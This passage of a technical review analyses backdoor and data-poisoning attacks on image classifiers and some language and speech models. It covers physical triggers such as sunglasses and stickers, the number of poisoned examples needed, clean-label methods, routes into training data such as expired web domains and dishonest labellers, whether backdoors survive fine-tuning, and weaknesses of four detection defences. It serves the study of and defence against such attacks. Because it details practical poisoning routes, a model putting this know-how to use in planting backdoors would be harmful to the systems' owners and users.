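| Chen and colleagues, faces | Pasted glasses | 57 | 0.01% | about 90%, on edited pictures |

The injection rates differ by a factor of about 2,500, but the numbers of poisoned examples differ by a factor of less than 40. Four of the five attacks used between about 50 and 150. The 25% rate also covers only the photographs used for fine-tuning. The models had already learned from large sets of clean faces, and the rate would be tiny if it included them.

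The number of poisoned examples probably matters more than their share of the training set. The attack loss is a sum over the poisoned examples, and the owner could add thousands of clean pictures of bare faces without contradicting the rule "sunglasses mean the target". Clean pictures of people in similar glasses do contradict it, so the number an attacker needs probably depends on how many of those there are. The share also has some effect, because training adjusts the model on small batches of pictures. In a very large dataset most batches contain no poisoned examples, and updates from those batches can partly undo what the model learned from the few that do.

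*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the share of poisoned images alone predicts an attack's success. The study kept the share at 1% and increased the training set from 500 images to 50,000, so the number of poisoned images rose from 5 to 500. One backdoor attack's success rate rose from 6% to 92%. The success rate of another attack, which makes the model misclassify one particular picture without any trigger, fell from 100% to 26%. A claim that an attack "needs 1% of the data" is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the dataset.

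### An attacker who reaches only part of the data

Wenger and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker, modelled on a dishonest crowdworker (someone paid online to collect or label pictures). They combined pictures of their ten volunteers with pictures of 65 public figures from the PubFig collection. The attacker could add only pictures of the volunteers, and a quarter of these were poisoned examples, labelled with the name of a randomly chosen public figure. They trained five models for each object.

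| Trigger (VGG16) | Success with all ten classes under the attacker's control | Success with 10 of 75 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 99% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 97% |
| Dot stickers | 100% | 85% |
| White tape | 98% | 68% |

The paper doesn't give the poisoned share of the whole training set. If every person had the same number of pictures, it would be

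$$0.25 \times \frac{10}{75} \approx 3.3\%$$

This share is well below 15%, and four of the six objects still worked almost perfectly. The stickers and the tape did worse, and the stickers' results varied a lot between targets. Some of the drop may come from the larger number of names or the choice of a public figure as the target, since these changed along with the share of poisoned examples.

The attacker in this test is less restricted than he seems. He can photograph only ten people, but he can label those pictures with the name of an eleventh, whose pictures he supposedly doesn't control. A crowdworker could do this if he typed in the names himself, but not if he was given a folder for each person and only added photographs to it.

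Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-World Scenarios*, studied such limits more systematically, though only with digital triggers on ordinary image collections. They limited the number of poisoned images, the classes these came from, or the collection (for example, by poisoning images from ImageNet and testing the attack on images from CIFAR-10). Each kind of limit lowered the attack's success rate.

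With the same number of poisoned images, attacks worked best when the images came from all classes and less well when they all came from one. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model learns. If every poisoned image shows a ship with a patch, the model can learn "ship with a patch" instead of "patch". The patch then works less well on a dog, because the ship is missing.

Photographs of a single person in sunglasses may therefore produce a backdoor that works well only for that person. That would be enough for an intruder who plans to wear the sunglasses himself, but an attacker who wants any member of a gang to get in would need photographs of several people. Taking the poisoned images from a different collection generally weakened the attack less than taking them all from a single class, which helps an attacker who has to take his photographs somewhere other than the place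 he wants to enter.

Attackers can recover some of the lost success. Li and colleagues used CLIP, a public model that matches pictures with text, to compute stronger triggers and to add faint noise that obscures the ordinary content of poisoned images, so that the network relies more on the trigger. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, 750 poisoned images (1.5% of the training set) gave a success rate of 88% with a simple patch on one network and over 98% with the computed triggers. But the computed triggers are faint patterns over the whole image, so a person couldn't wear them. The noise is more relevant to physical attacks because an attacker could combine it with any trigger, including a photographed object.

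### The smallest dose a model will learn from

These experiments measure how much poisoned data a chosen attack needs, but a model's owner doesn't know which attack to expect. In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) proposed that owners poison their own training data in a test and measure how little poisoned data an attack needs to succeed. They call the result the resistance point, defined as the poisoned share of the data at which the attack's success rate rises fastest before levelling off. In practice, they use the share at which the attack reaches about half its maximum success rate.

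Their standard test uses a random pattern that covers 5% of the picture. They chose it because it is easier to learn than a realistic trigger, so real attacks should need more examples. On CIFAR-10, the resistance point was three of the 50,000 training images, or 0.006%. Training made ten passes over the data, so poisoned images came up about 30 times in half a million.

The researchers then tested more realistic triggers, including a pixel pattern that changed size and position from picture to picture, as a physical object would. They also looked for training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of images per batch, that make a model harder to poison. The table converts their percentages into numbers of images.

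| Trigger on CIFAR-10 | Resistance point | Number of images | Number with the more resistant settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large fixed pattern | 0.006% | 3 | 16 |
| Faint pattern, correct labels | 0.018% | 9 | 33 |
| Single pixel | 0.194% | 97 | 294 |
| Pattern that moves and changes size | 0.256% | 128 | 388 |

The moving pattern needed about 40 times as many images as the large fixed one, and 128 images is close to the numbers in the first table. This supports the idea that a physical trigger requires more poisoned images because its appearance varies. However, this was a simulation, with no real object in front of a camera. Also, 128 images gave only about half the maximum success rate, so an attacker who wants 90% would need more.

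Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call backdoors with triggers as large as their test pattern "pointless", because a computed patch of that size can fool a model that nobody has tampered with. This objection applies better to digital triggers than to sunglasses. On a face that fills the frame, sunglasses can easily cover 5% of the picture, but an ordinary pair from a shop would seldom make a model without a backdoor give the target's name. Large worn objects may therefore be as quick for models to learn as the test pattern, while still giving an attacker a good reason to use a backdoor.

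With the more resistant settings, attackers had to poison three to five times as many images, and clean accuracy fell by about three percentage points. Raising the number of poisoned images needed roughly ninefold lowered accuracy by 15 points. Resistance also did more harm to rare classes. When the researchers removed 90% of the cat pictures from CIFAR-10, the resistant settings lowered accuracy on cats, because a model that does not learn from small groups of unusual examples also misses some legitimate ones. This would be a concern for the maker of a sign recogniser, since some important signs are rare.

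### What the 250-document study means for images

In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to put a backdoor into language models of several sizes. The number needed stayed about the same even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. If this were also true of images, a dataset's size would offer almost no protection.

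The measurements in *Mithridates* don't fit a constant number of poisoned images. The resistance point was about 51 images (0.004%) for ImageNet and three for CIFAR-10, a 17-fold increase for a training set about 26 times as large. This comparison can't settle the question either, because the tasks, numbers of classes and training settings also differed. A proper test would train image models on growing amounts of the same kind of data while keeping the number of poisoned images fixed.

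There are other reasons the result may not carry over to image classifiers. The trigger in the language study was a short piece of text, identical in every document, while sunglasses look different in every photograph. One document can also provide hundreds of corrections, because a language model learns by predicting each next piece of text, while an image classifier gets only one label per picture. On the other hand, image models usually go through their training data many times, which gives each poisoned picture more influence.

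Even if about 250 poisoned pictures turned out to be the number needed, the practical significance would depend on the size of the training set. A small set takes little work to poison, but the poisoned pictures are hard to hide. In ImageNet, 250 pictures are 0.02% of the data. Added to the 428 staff photographs in the volunteer study, they would make up 37%, and anyone who opened the folders would see them.

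### Why correct labels make the attack harder

All the attacks in the first table use false labels. A person who compares the photographs with the names can spot a poisoned example without knowing anything about backdoors, because the face doesn't match the name. This check fails in a clean-label attack, where every poisoned example keeps a correct label.

The simplest version would be to photograph the target in the sunglasses and label the pictures with his own name. An accomplice on the staff could supply such pictures of himself quite openly. The trouble is that the model can already explain the label by the face, and has little reason to learn anything about the sunglasses. The standard loss for classifiers makes this precise. If $z_y$ is the score for the labelled answer and $p_y$ is the probability the model gives it, then

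$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_y} = p_y - 1$$

The further this value is from zero, the more strongly training pushes the score up. It is −0.01 for a correctly labelled face that the model recognises with 99% probability. For a stranger's face labelled with the target's name, where the model gives that label a probability of 1%, it is −0.99, so training on the false label pushes the score up about 99 times as strongly.

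The simple version did work for Dao and colleagues when the target normally wore black-framed glasses, probably because the model already associated his name with something similar to the trigger.

Most clean-label attacks instead make small changes to the pixels. Some changes make the picture harder to recognise by its normal features, so the model is more likely to rely on the trigger. Others cause the network to process a picture of the target as if it showed somebody else wearing the trigger, although a person would still see only the target. The attacker only has to edit the picture files he contributes, and the trigger at the door can still be a real object.

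Schwarzschild and colleagues tested two attacks of this kind with digital triggers. They first repeated the original experiments as closely as they could, then changed one part of the set-up at a time. For each test, they ran 100 trials with randomly chosen classes.

| Set-up | Success with a faint patch in the poisoned pictures | Success with no patch in the poisoned pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the original experiment | 86% | 69% |
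| ResNet-18, a widely used network | 80% | 18% |
| Smaller changes to the pixels | 10% | 59% |
| Ordinary training, with flipped and cropped pictures | 1% | 11% |
| Common benchmark on CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | 1% | 3% |

Routine choices that the model's owner made without security in mind were enough to stop both attacks. In the common benchmark, the attacker could poison 500 of 50,000 images and change each pixel by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. The original experiments had often allowed larger changes. In some of the attacks examined, these changes visibly distorted the images, so a picture no longer looked normal even though its label was technically correct.

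This is strong evidence against those two methods, but much weaker evidence against physical backdoors with false labels. Wenger and colleagues also flipped, rotated and shifted their training pictures, and their attacks still worked on widely used networks. This is probably because flipping and cropping disturb a carefully computed change to the pixels, while sunglasses still look like sunglasses when the picture is flipped.

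Some clean-label attacks are strong. The one in *Mithridates* needed only nine images to reach the resistance point. However, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov strengthened it by allowing changes of up to 32 brightness steps, four times the limit in the benchmark, and the trigger was a faint pattern, not an object. The two results suggest that it is hard to make a clean-label attack strong while keeping the changes nearly invisible, though later methods may improve on this.

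A physical trigger can work without false labels. The best evidence with real objects is still the study by Dao and colleagues, in which sunglasses worked as a trigger for every pair of people tried once the pixel changes were strong enough. With fainter changes, the results depended heavily on the pair, and an attacker who can't train a similar model beforehand can't know whether the attack will work for his pair.

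Correct labels also limit how many examples an attacker can poison, since every one has to show the target. In a dataset with 1,000 equally large classes, a whole class is only 0.1% of the data. As Schwarzschild and colleagues point out, an attacker who controlled 10% of the target's class would control 0.01% of the dataset. The moving pattern in *Mithridates* needed 0.256% of the data to be poisoned, although that was on a dataset with ten classes. An attacker who can add new pictures of the target, rather than alter existing ones, can exceed this limit, but the class will look suspiciously large.

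### What the examples cost to make

Photographing people in sunglasses takes an afternoon if the attack needs about 100 pictures. Collecting images takes much more work when the attack needs varied scenes, as in the T-shirt studies, which used thousands of video frames. Attackers can avoid taking photographs in several ways.

One way to make poisoned examples is to paste a picture of the object into existing photographs. Wenger and colleagues photographed the sunglasses and the bandana against a blank background, cut them out and placed them on clean pictures of the volunteers. They trained models at injection rates from 0 to 40%, for five targets, and tested them on people wearing the real objects. The success rates closely followed those for test pictures with pasted objects, and both were high. An attacker who has pictures of the accessory and some portraits of the victim's staff may therefore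 not need anyone to pose.

This saving is probably limited to pictures like portraits, since the usual way of pasting triggers failed in Doan and colleagues' road videos. Image generators could make more natural pictures of people with a chosen object, but it is also uncertain whether a backdoor learned from those pictures would respond to the real object, as it must to be useful to an intruder.

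Another way is to change only the pictures' labels. The umbrella attack did this for object detectors. *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, a later paper from Wenger's group, describes a search for suitable pictures in ImageNet and Open Images, a large public collection whose labels list every object in a picture. In the paper's example, relabelling all pictures of a table with a pencil on it as "chair" would make the pencil a trigger.

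The researchers represent the collection as a network in which each point is a kind of object. A line joins two objects that appear together, and its weight is the number of pictures they share. A good trigger has heavy lines to many other objects, because it appears often enough with each of them. The search also avoids groups of objects that often appear with one another. If guitars and scarves were usually in the same pictures, the model could connect scarves, rather than the trigger, with the target label. For jeans as the trigger, the method found a group that included skateboards, guitars and motorcycles.

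The researchers report that models trained on such datasets behave like those trained on specially taken photographs. They wrote the tool to save other researchers work, since their own earlier study had needed more than 3,000 photographs. An attacker who can change labels could use the same idea to save work.

But relabelling has a difficulty that new photographs of a rare object don't have, because the dataset may already contain correctly labelled examples of the same combination. Suppose that an attacker relabels a fraction $r$ of the pictures that show a guitar with jeans, and that nothing else distinguishes them from the others. The loss is then smallest when the model gives the target label a probability of

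$$p = r$$

for any such picture. The target label wins only if $r$ is more than one half. With 2,000 pictures of the combination, that is more than 1,000 false labels, even if they are a tiny share of the whole collection. The umbrella attack may be an example. It became reliable above 0.9% of the data, or about 1,060 pictures. If the 1,779 pictures that the researchers relabelled were all those with the right arrangement of person and umbrella, this would be about 60% of them.

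A trigger as common as jeans would also repeatedly activate the backdoor by accident. A rare object avoids both problems, but the attacker has to make the poisoned examples himself and get them into the dataset.

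## Who can reach the training data or the model?

An attacker with a hundred photographs of people in sunglasses still has to get them into the training set. The best evidence on how often an outsider could do that is a survey of 271 practitioners that Grosse and colleagues ran between April and July 2023. Of these, 71.6% said third parties had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said the data was publicly accessible. A backdoor attack normally requires access to both the training data and the inputs the model receives in use, and only 4.7% of respondents, or about 13 people, gave outsiders both.

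For a physical trigger, the 6.6% figure is probably more relevant, because anyone can walk up to a camera, even if its owner doesn't consider the system open. If the respondents were a random sample of people in such jobs, the true figure could be from about 4% to 10%.

The researchers compared these answers with an earlier review of 32 papers on backdoors. The attacker altered between 10 and 30% of the training data in 20 of the papers, and less than 10% in the other 12. Few companies would let an outsider alter close to 10% of their data, so the criticism of those 20 papers is fair. But the number of poisoned images probably matters more than their share of the data, so an outsider who can reach 1% of a large dataset may have enough access to plant a backdoor.

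### Public pictures in private datasets

A company that restricts access to its finished dataset may still have collected some of the images from places where anyone could post them. Grosse and colleagues therefore also asked what share of the training data came from public sources such as the internet. The table shows the answers from respondents who had said that outsiders had no access to their training data.

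| Share of training data from public sources | Respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 47.1% |
| 1–5% | 6.6% |
| 5–10% | 9.1% |
| 10–15% | 4.1% |
| 25–50% | 5.0% |
| 50–75% | 7.4% |
| More than 75% | 10.0% |

At least 42% of the people who called their training data inaccessible had therefore taken some of it from public sources. The questionnaire offered no option between 15 and 25%. Even a small public share can be enough for an attack. If a company takes 3% of its 100,000 pictures from the web, 100 poisoned pictures would be one in 30 of the web pictures and one in 1,000 of the whole set.

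The survey can't show how many of those companies an attacker could reach. It doesn't cover how they check public data before using it, and a respondent might not know if somebody had tampered with a picture at its source. Companies with more AI experience tended to use less public data, though the correlation was weak (−0.24). That may be some reassurance about large carmakers, which have been training models for years.

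The survey also covered AI in general. Only 9.2% of respondents, about 25 people, worked in the car industry or for its suppliers, and 15.5% worked in healthcare. The researchers did not analyse whether access differed between industries. More than half of all respondents worked with inputs of between 10 and 1,000 numbers, whereas a colour photograph 224 pixels square contains about 150,000, so most of them probably didn't build the kind of image classifier this report covers. Respondents were unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, personal contacts and online groups for AI practitioners. People who join such groups may run their projects more carefully than others, or may just be more willing to talk about them.

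The answers cover access by third parties but not by the companies' own staff, so the figures provide little evidence about the insider that Chen and colleagues had in mind.

### Four ways into the data

Depending on how attackers gain access to a dataset, they may be able to choose the pictures, the labels or both. Most of the successful physical attacks used false labels, which require control of the labels.

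| Route | Who could use it | Chooses the picture | Chooses the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web pictures | Anyone | Yes | Partly, through captions and tags |
| Paid labelling | Crowdworkers, labelling firms | Usually not | Yes |
| Scenes staged for vehicles that collect data | Anyone along the route | Yes | Usually not |
| Work on the data team | Employees, contractors | Yes | Yes |

The cheapest way to tamper with very large collections is through the web. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2024), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues studied collections that consist of lists of web addresses and captions, from which each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of the domain names on a list have expired since the publisher compiled it, and whoever buys one controls what later users download from it. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control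 of 0.01% of the roughly 400 million captioned pictures in LAION-400M. That is around 40,000 pictures, hundreds of times as many as most of the face attacks needed.

The caption stays the same when the buyer changes the picture, so the buyer can create false labels without editing the list. But the buyer can use only captions attached to addresses that are for sale. These may well include some for stop signs, but hardly any for a particular employee of a particular firm. The publisher can also add a checksum for each picture (a short code computed from the file) so that users can reject any picture that has changed, though they will also lose pictures that websites have merely resized.

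Collections like LAION-400M mostly serve to train general-purpose models, which other developers then adapt. An attack on a door camera or a car by this route would have to survive that second round of training. If the attacker wants to reach a smaller set that a company collects from the web for itself, he has to post pictures and hope that the company picks them up. Where it keeps a fraction $q$ of the suitable pictures online, he needs to post about

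$$\frac{m}{q}$$

pictures to get $m$ of them in. For 100 poisoned examples and $q$ = 1%, that is 10,000 pictures, and so many similar ones might attract attention.

Labelling work gives an attacker the other half of what he needs. As the umbrella attack showed, a dishonest annotator wouldn't need to photograph anything. How much one crowdworker can do depends on how the owner combines the labels. Suppose that a fraction $s$ of the workers are in on the attack and that the owner has three randomly chosen workers label each picture and takes the majority. The attackers then decide the label with probability

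$$3s^2(1-s) + s^3$$

If three workers label each picture and the majority decides, attackers who make up 10% of the workforce would control the labels of 2.8% of the pictures. Of 1,000 pictures that show the trigger object, they would mislabel about 28, compared with 100 if one worker labelled each picture. Recruiting a tenth of the workforce would take a large conspiracy, and 28 pictures might not be enough. Majority voting offers no protection if the owner sends all the pictures to one firm with a dishonest manager, because all three workers answer to that manager.

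Anyone can also influence training data collected by vehicles that record the streets, by putting an object where the cameras will see it. This costs almost nothing, but it gives the attacker little control over the label. If he sticks yellow notes on stop signs, annotators will still label the signs "stop", and the pictures will train the model to ignore the notes, which is the opposite of what he wants. He could put the notes on speed-limit signs instead, so that the correct label is also the target label. But that is the weakest form of clean-label attack, and he can't strengthen it by changing pixels if he never handles the files.

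The label may be easier to influence when a model learns to steer by imitating recorded human driving. The driver's action is the label, so a person whose car contributes recordings supplies both the scene and its label. That person would still have to get enough recordings past any selection by the manufacturer, and they would be only a few trips among many.

An employee or contractor who prepares the training data has the best access. He can choose the pictures and labels, he knows the rest of the set, and he may know which training settings the company uses. In a small organisation that fine-tunes a classifier on staff photographs, one person may well handle all the photographs. His main risk is punishment, and how likely that is depends on whether the company records who added or changed each file.

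### Tracking data by contributor

In *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks*, Dawson, Umer and Polikar (2022) propose using such a record during training as well as after an incident. They point out that a poisoned dataset has at least two sources, because the attacker's examples must be mixed with genuine ones. If the owner tags each example with its contributor (an anonymous number is enough), they can limit how far one contributor's false labels spread.

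The method trains a separate model for each contributor. That model learns from the contributor's pictures with their labels, and from everybody else's pictures without labels. When a new picture arrives, all the models classify it and their answers are combined, for example by majority vote. A dishonest contributor can put a backdoor into his own model, but the others never see his false labels. With $J$ models, of which $k$ contain the same backdoor, the majority still gives the right answer as long as the honest models are right and

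$$k < \frac{J}{2}$$

The owner doesn't need to know which contributor is dishonest or what the trigger looks like. Dawson and colleagues tested the method with digital triggers on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, and left out face recognition for ethical reasons. The table shows the models' accuracy.

| Images | Ordinary training: clean | Ordinary training: with trigger | Contributor tracking: clean | Contributor tracking: with trigger |
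|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.0% | 9.8% | 97.6% | 97.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.3% | 12.3% | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| German traffic signs | 93.5% | 0.5% | 98.1% | 97.6% |

These results are very good. The method does not depend on the trigger being digital, so sunglasses in one contributor's photographs should affect the other models no more than a pasted square would. Clean accuracy even rose on two of the three datasets, probably because a single model was compared with a group of models that were also trained differently.

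This method is hard to apply because real contributors rarely supply similar data. A model trained on one person's labels can only learn the classes that person labelled. In the crowdworker test by Wenger and colleagues, the attacker photographed ten people out of 75. A model trained on an honest worker's photographs of ten people could not recognise the other 65, so there would be no useful vote on most faces. The method is therefore a poor fit for a staff database, though it suits road-sign data when many suppliers each label all kinds of sign.

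It also relies on each tag matching an independent person. An attacker can open several accounts on a crowdworking site, and a labelling firm that annotates the entire dataset counts as one contributor, so nobody can outvote it. Pictures from the web often have no reliable contributor. Training and running one model per contributor also takes a lot of computation when there are thousands of contributors, although the owner could reduce this by sorting them into a few dozen groups.

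Unlabelled pictures can do harm too. Carlini showed in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) that an attacker could make a model misclassify a chosen picture by adding unlabelled examples equal to 0.1% of the dataset. That attack targets individual pictures and uses no trigger object, but it works against the same kind of training that Dawson and colleagues rely on to make the other contributors' pictures safe. In their scheme, one attacker's unlabelled pictures are used to train every model.

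Keeping the tags takes much less work than training all those models, and it has some value by itself. An owner who discovers one poisoned picture can look up everything else from the same source, and this may deter an insider who knows about the tags.

### Models that others have trained

An attacker who supplies a finished model doesn't need access to the victim's data, so figures on access to training data cover only part of the problem. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48.1% of respondents fine-tuned third-party models, about seven times as many as had publicly accessible training data. Only 24.3% said that they used no third-party models. Many of the models presumably came from well-known publishers, so these figures don't mean that half of all systems are open to attack.

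Concern about outsourced training was the original motive for research on backdoored image classifiers. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who co-wrote *BadNets*, told a reporter in 2017 that the team had become alarmed because more and more people were outsourcing the training of their networks. Quartz's *Researchers built an invisible backdoor to hack AI's decisions* describes three ways a backdoored model could reach a customer: a cloud provider could sell it, an intruder could swap it for a model on the provider's server, or somebody could publish it as free software.

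Dawson and colleagues argue that a dishonest provider is unrealistic because companies rarely outsource training, and a provider caught planting a backdoor would suffer "irreparable harm" to its reputation. They describe any privileged access by an attacker to the training process as a catastrophic security failure, and regard attacks through ordinary contributions to a shared dataset as the practical threat.

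The argument about reputation is convincing for an established company that sells models under its own name, because it would risk its whole business for one attack and a customer who discovered the backdoor would know whom to blame. The argument is much weaker for the other two cases in Quartz. An intruder on the provider's server or a dishonest employee ruins the provider's reputation, not his own. Someone who publishes a free model from a new account has hardly any reputation to lose, though careful customers will also be slower to trust him.

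Whether outsourcing is rare depends on whether it includes downloading a network that someone else has trained. Hiring a firm to train a network to order may be unusual, but downloading one is common, according to the survey's figures, and gives the supplier the same control over the training. However, a hired firm knows the task, the labels and perhaps the building where the cameras will hang. A publisher of free models has to guess these, and so would find it hard to prepare a backdoor that makes a particular intruder pass for a particular employee.

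A customer is more likely to use somebody else's model when it is expensive to train. In *VillainNet*, Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues (2025) give the example of SuperNets, large networks that contain many smaller ones sharing the same parameters, up to $10^{19}$ in the design they tested. A car could switch to a slower, more accurate network in a storm and a faster one in sunshine. Training a SuperNet can take more than a thousand hours on graphics processors, so organisations often share trained SuperNets. Oygenblik and colleagues consider a poisoned public model, a malicious insider and malware on the training servers to be realistic routes for an attack. They also mention federated learning, in which many devices train a common model by sending in changes to its parameters, but know of no documented case.

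Their attack confines the backdoor to whichever smaller network the attacker has chosen. In the example, a sign recogniser would misread a sign with the trigger only when the car has slowed down for a storm and switched to its largest network. This could be an advantage for a physical trigger, because a sticker left on a sign would have no effect on most days and accidental activations would be rarer. However, the attacker would have to wait for bad weather and know how the car chooses between networks. An attacker who publishes a free model couldn't count on knowing this, but the researchers suggest that he could work it out from the system's code.

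Georgia Tech's press release, *Researchers Warn AI 'Blind Spot' Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles*, goes much further, describing the attack as almost certain to succeed once triggered and as giving the attacker control of the vehicle. Making a classifier misread a sign would not by itself give an attacker control of a car. The success rate of about 99% comes from two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, and in the worked example the trigger was a black square added to the image files.

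### Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning

Most customers adapt a downloaded model before they use it, and the backdoor has to survive this. What happens depends largely on which parameters the customer changes. A classifier can be written as

$$\text{answer} = g(f(x))$$

where $f$ turns the picture $x$ into a list of features and $g$ turns the features into a label. The cheapest way to adapt the model is to keep $f$ and train a new $g$ on one's own pictures. Whatever the backdoor does to the features then remains in place.

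An earlier attack by Jia and colleagues, which *BadBone* (2026) describes, exploits this directly. The attacker trains $f$ to produce nearly the same features for any picture with the trigger as for pictures of the target class:

$$f(x_{\text{trigger}}) \approx f(x_{\text{target}})$$

A new $g$ that works on pictures of the target will generally give the same answer when the trigger is present, because its input is almost the same in both cases. Training $g$ alone cannot reliably separate the two cases. The attack works only if the customer's task still includes the target class, so the attacker has to guess at least one of the customer's labels.

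Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives when the labels change. They took their backdoored model for American road signs, kept the layers that extract features, and retrained the last layers to recognise Swedish signs. The neurons that responded to the trigger remained. After the researchers strengthened those neurons, the trigger lowered the new model's accuracy by about 25% on average. The backdoor had survived, but it no longer let an attacker reliably choose the wrong answer. That might be enough for an attacker who wants cars to misread signs at random, but not for an intruder who needs to be identified as someone with access to a building.

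If the customer trains all the parameters, the outcome is harder to predict. Ordinary fine-tuning data contains no trigger, so the loss doesn't directly penalize the backdoor. The backdoor fades only if learning the new task changes some of the parameters it depends on. Correctly labelled pictures of the trigger, if the customer's data includes any, weaken the backdoor much more directly. The backdoored model gets them badly wrong, so each one has a strong effect on training, as the falsely labelled pictures did when the attacker planted the backdoor.

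The most recent measurements come from speech recognition. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor triggered by a particular person's voice. The attacker controls the model's fine-tuning and needs only a few minutes of the target's recorded speech. Afterwards the model transcribes other people more or less normally, but replaces what the target says with a fixed phrase. As with a physical trigger, the sensor records the voice directly, so nobody has to edit the recording. The researchers then retrained the backdoored models on clean speech, as an unsuspecting customer might. The table gives the attack success rates for two voices.

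| Model | Target's voice | Before retraining | After, on a different speech collection | After, on the same collection without the target | After, with the target included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | Dev Patel | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Whisper-medium | Naomi Watts | 66.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | Dev Patel | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | Naomi Watts | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0.0% |

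Retraining Whisper, a model that only transcribes speech, removed the backdoor almost completely whatever clean data the researchers used. Qwen, a language model that accepts sound, kept much of it. For Naomi Watts's voice, retraining on the different collection removed only about a tenth of the attack's success. Krčo and colleagues call retraining the clearest defence at present, but in their results its effect depends on the model. They tested only two voices, so they couldn't tell why one backdoor lasted longer than the other.

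Retraining worked on both models when the data included the target's voice with correct transcripts. The equivalent for a face recogniser would be correctly labelled photographs of people wearing the trigger. A company whose staff photographs include people in sunglasses might remove a sunglasses backdoor by retraining on them, without knowing it was there. A maker of sign recognisers is less likely to have pictures of stop signs with yellow notes, and without them would have to rely on ordinary retraining. It is uncertain whether the speech results carry over to images, because the models and the training differ so much.

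A backdoor can also spread from one network to others that share its parameters. When Oygenblik and colleagues fine-tuned a whole SuperNet on German traffic signs, with the black square on 10% of the pictures, practically all of the smaller networks they sampled learned the backdoor. When they trained only one of the smaller networks on the poisoned pictures, the attack's success rate still rose above 50% in all but the smallest of the others. They needed a specially designed loss function to confine the backdoor to one network. A customer who extracts a small network from a poisoned SuperNet to run on a cheap camera will therefore probably get the backdoor too, unless the attacker has deliberately confined it to another network.

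*BadBone* describes a backdoor that works only after the customer adapts the model through prompt learning, which takes less computation than fine-tuning and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The customer computes a pattern of pixels, called the prompt, and adds it to every picture so that the model gives useful answers for a new task. The attack needs both the prompt and the trigger. According to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, the trigger alone succeeded 0.10% of the time in one test, the same rate as on a model without a backdoor. After the researchers adapted the model, the rate was close to 99%.

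Since prompt learning doesn't alter the model's parameters, it can't overwrite a backdoor as fine-tuning sometimes does. The attacker doesn't need the customer's data or the prompt. He can prepare the model with broadly similar pictures, but he has to guess the task fairly well. In one case where the pictures were too far from the real task, the trigger still worked, but the adapted model was close to useless at its proper job, and no customer would have kept it. The customer also has to use the provider's recommended scheme for translating the model's old labels into new ones, which is a plausible mistake for someone following the instructions supplied with a download. A company that fine-tunes its models in the usual way isn't exposed to this attack.

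## Can a backdoor be found before it is used?

An owner who can't keep attackers away from the training data or the model may still find the backdoor before anyone uses it. Accuracy on clean images reveals little, so researchers have written software that examines the model, the training data or the images from the camera. Wenger and colleagues tried four such defences on their face recognition models, which had backdoors triggered by real objects. Researchers had previously tested all four only on digital triggers.

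### Four defences and their assumptions

Neural Cleanse examines the finished model. For each label $t$, it computes the smallest change that makes the model give that label to every picture. The change consists of a mask $M$, which marks the pixels to replace, and a pattern $P$ to put there:

$$\min_{M,P} \; \sum_{i} \ell\big(\theta,\; (1-M)\odot x_i + M\odot P,\; t\big) + \lambda\,|M|$$

Here $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, $|M|$ is the size of the mask, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search penalizes large masks. Suppose it takes a patch of 3,000 pixels to make the model label every face as any one of nine employees, but only 400 pixels to make it label every face as the tenth. The tenth label is then probably the target. Neural Cleanse converts this gap into an anomaly score and reports a backdoor if the score is above 2. The method assumes that the trigger is small.

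Activation Clustering examines the training data. It records how strongly the network's neurons respond to each picture and compares the responses. It assumes that poisoned examples activate different neurons from clean ones. Spectral Signatures makes a similar assumption but looks for statistical outliers. If $r_i$ is the list of features that the network computes for picture $i$, $\bar r$ the average for all pictures with the same label, and $v$ the direction in which those pictures differ most, the score is

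$$s_i = \big((r_i - \bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The owner removes the pictures with the highest scores and trains the model again.

STRIP works while the system is in use. It blends each new picture with several random clean ones and looks at the model's answers. An ordinary face blended with other faces should give varied answers. If the answer stays the same, something in the picture is probably forcing it. STRIP measures the variation as entropy:

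$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability the model gives to label $k$. With ten labels, $H$ is 0 when the model gives all the probability to one label and about 3.3 when it gives each label the same probability. This defence relies on the trigger still working after blending.

### Results on real objects

In these tests the attacker had poisoned 25% of the training data. The table gives the results for the six objects that worked as triggers, averaged over the ten possible targets.

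| Trigger | Neural Cleanse: models flagged | Activation Clustering: poisoned data found | Spectral Signatures: poisoned data found | STRIP: trigger pictures detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 60% | 43% | 44% | 34% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 47% | 41% | 41% |
| Bandana | 0% | 42% | 45% | 39% |
| Tattoo, outline | 0% | 54% | 43% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0% | 48% | 44% | 21% |

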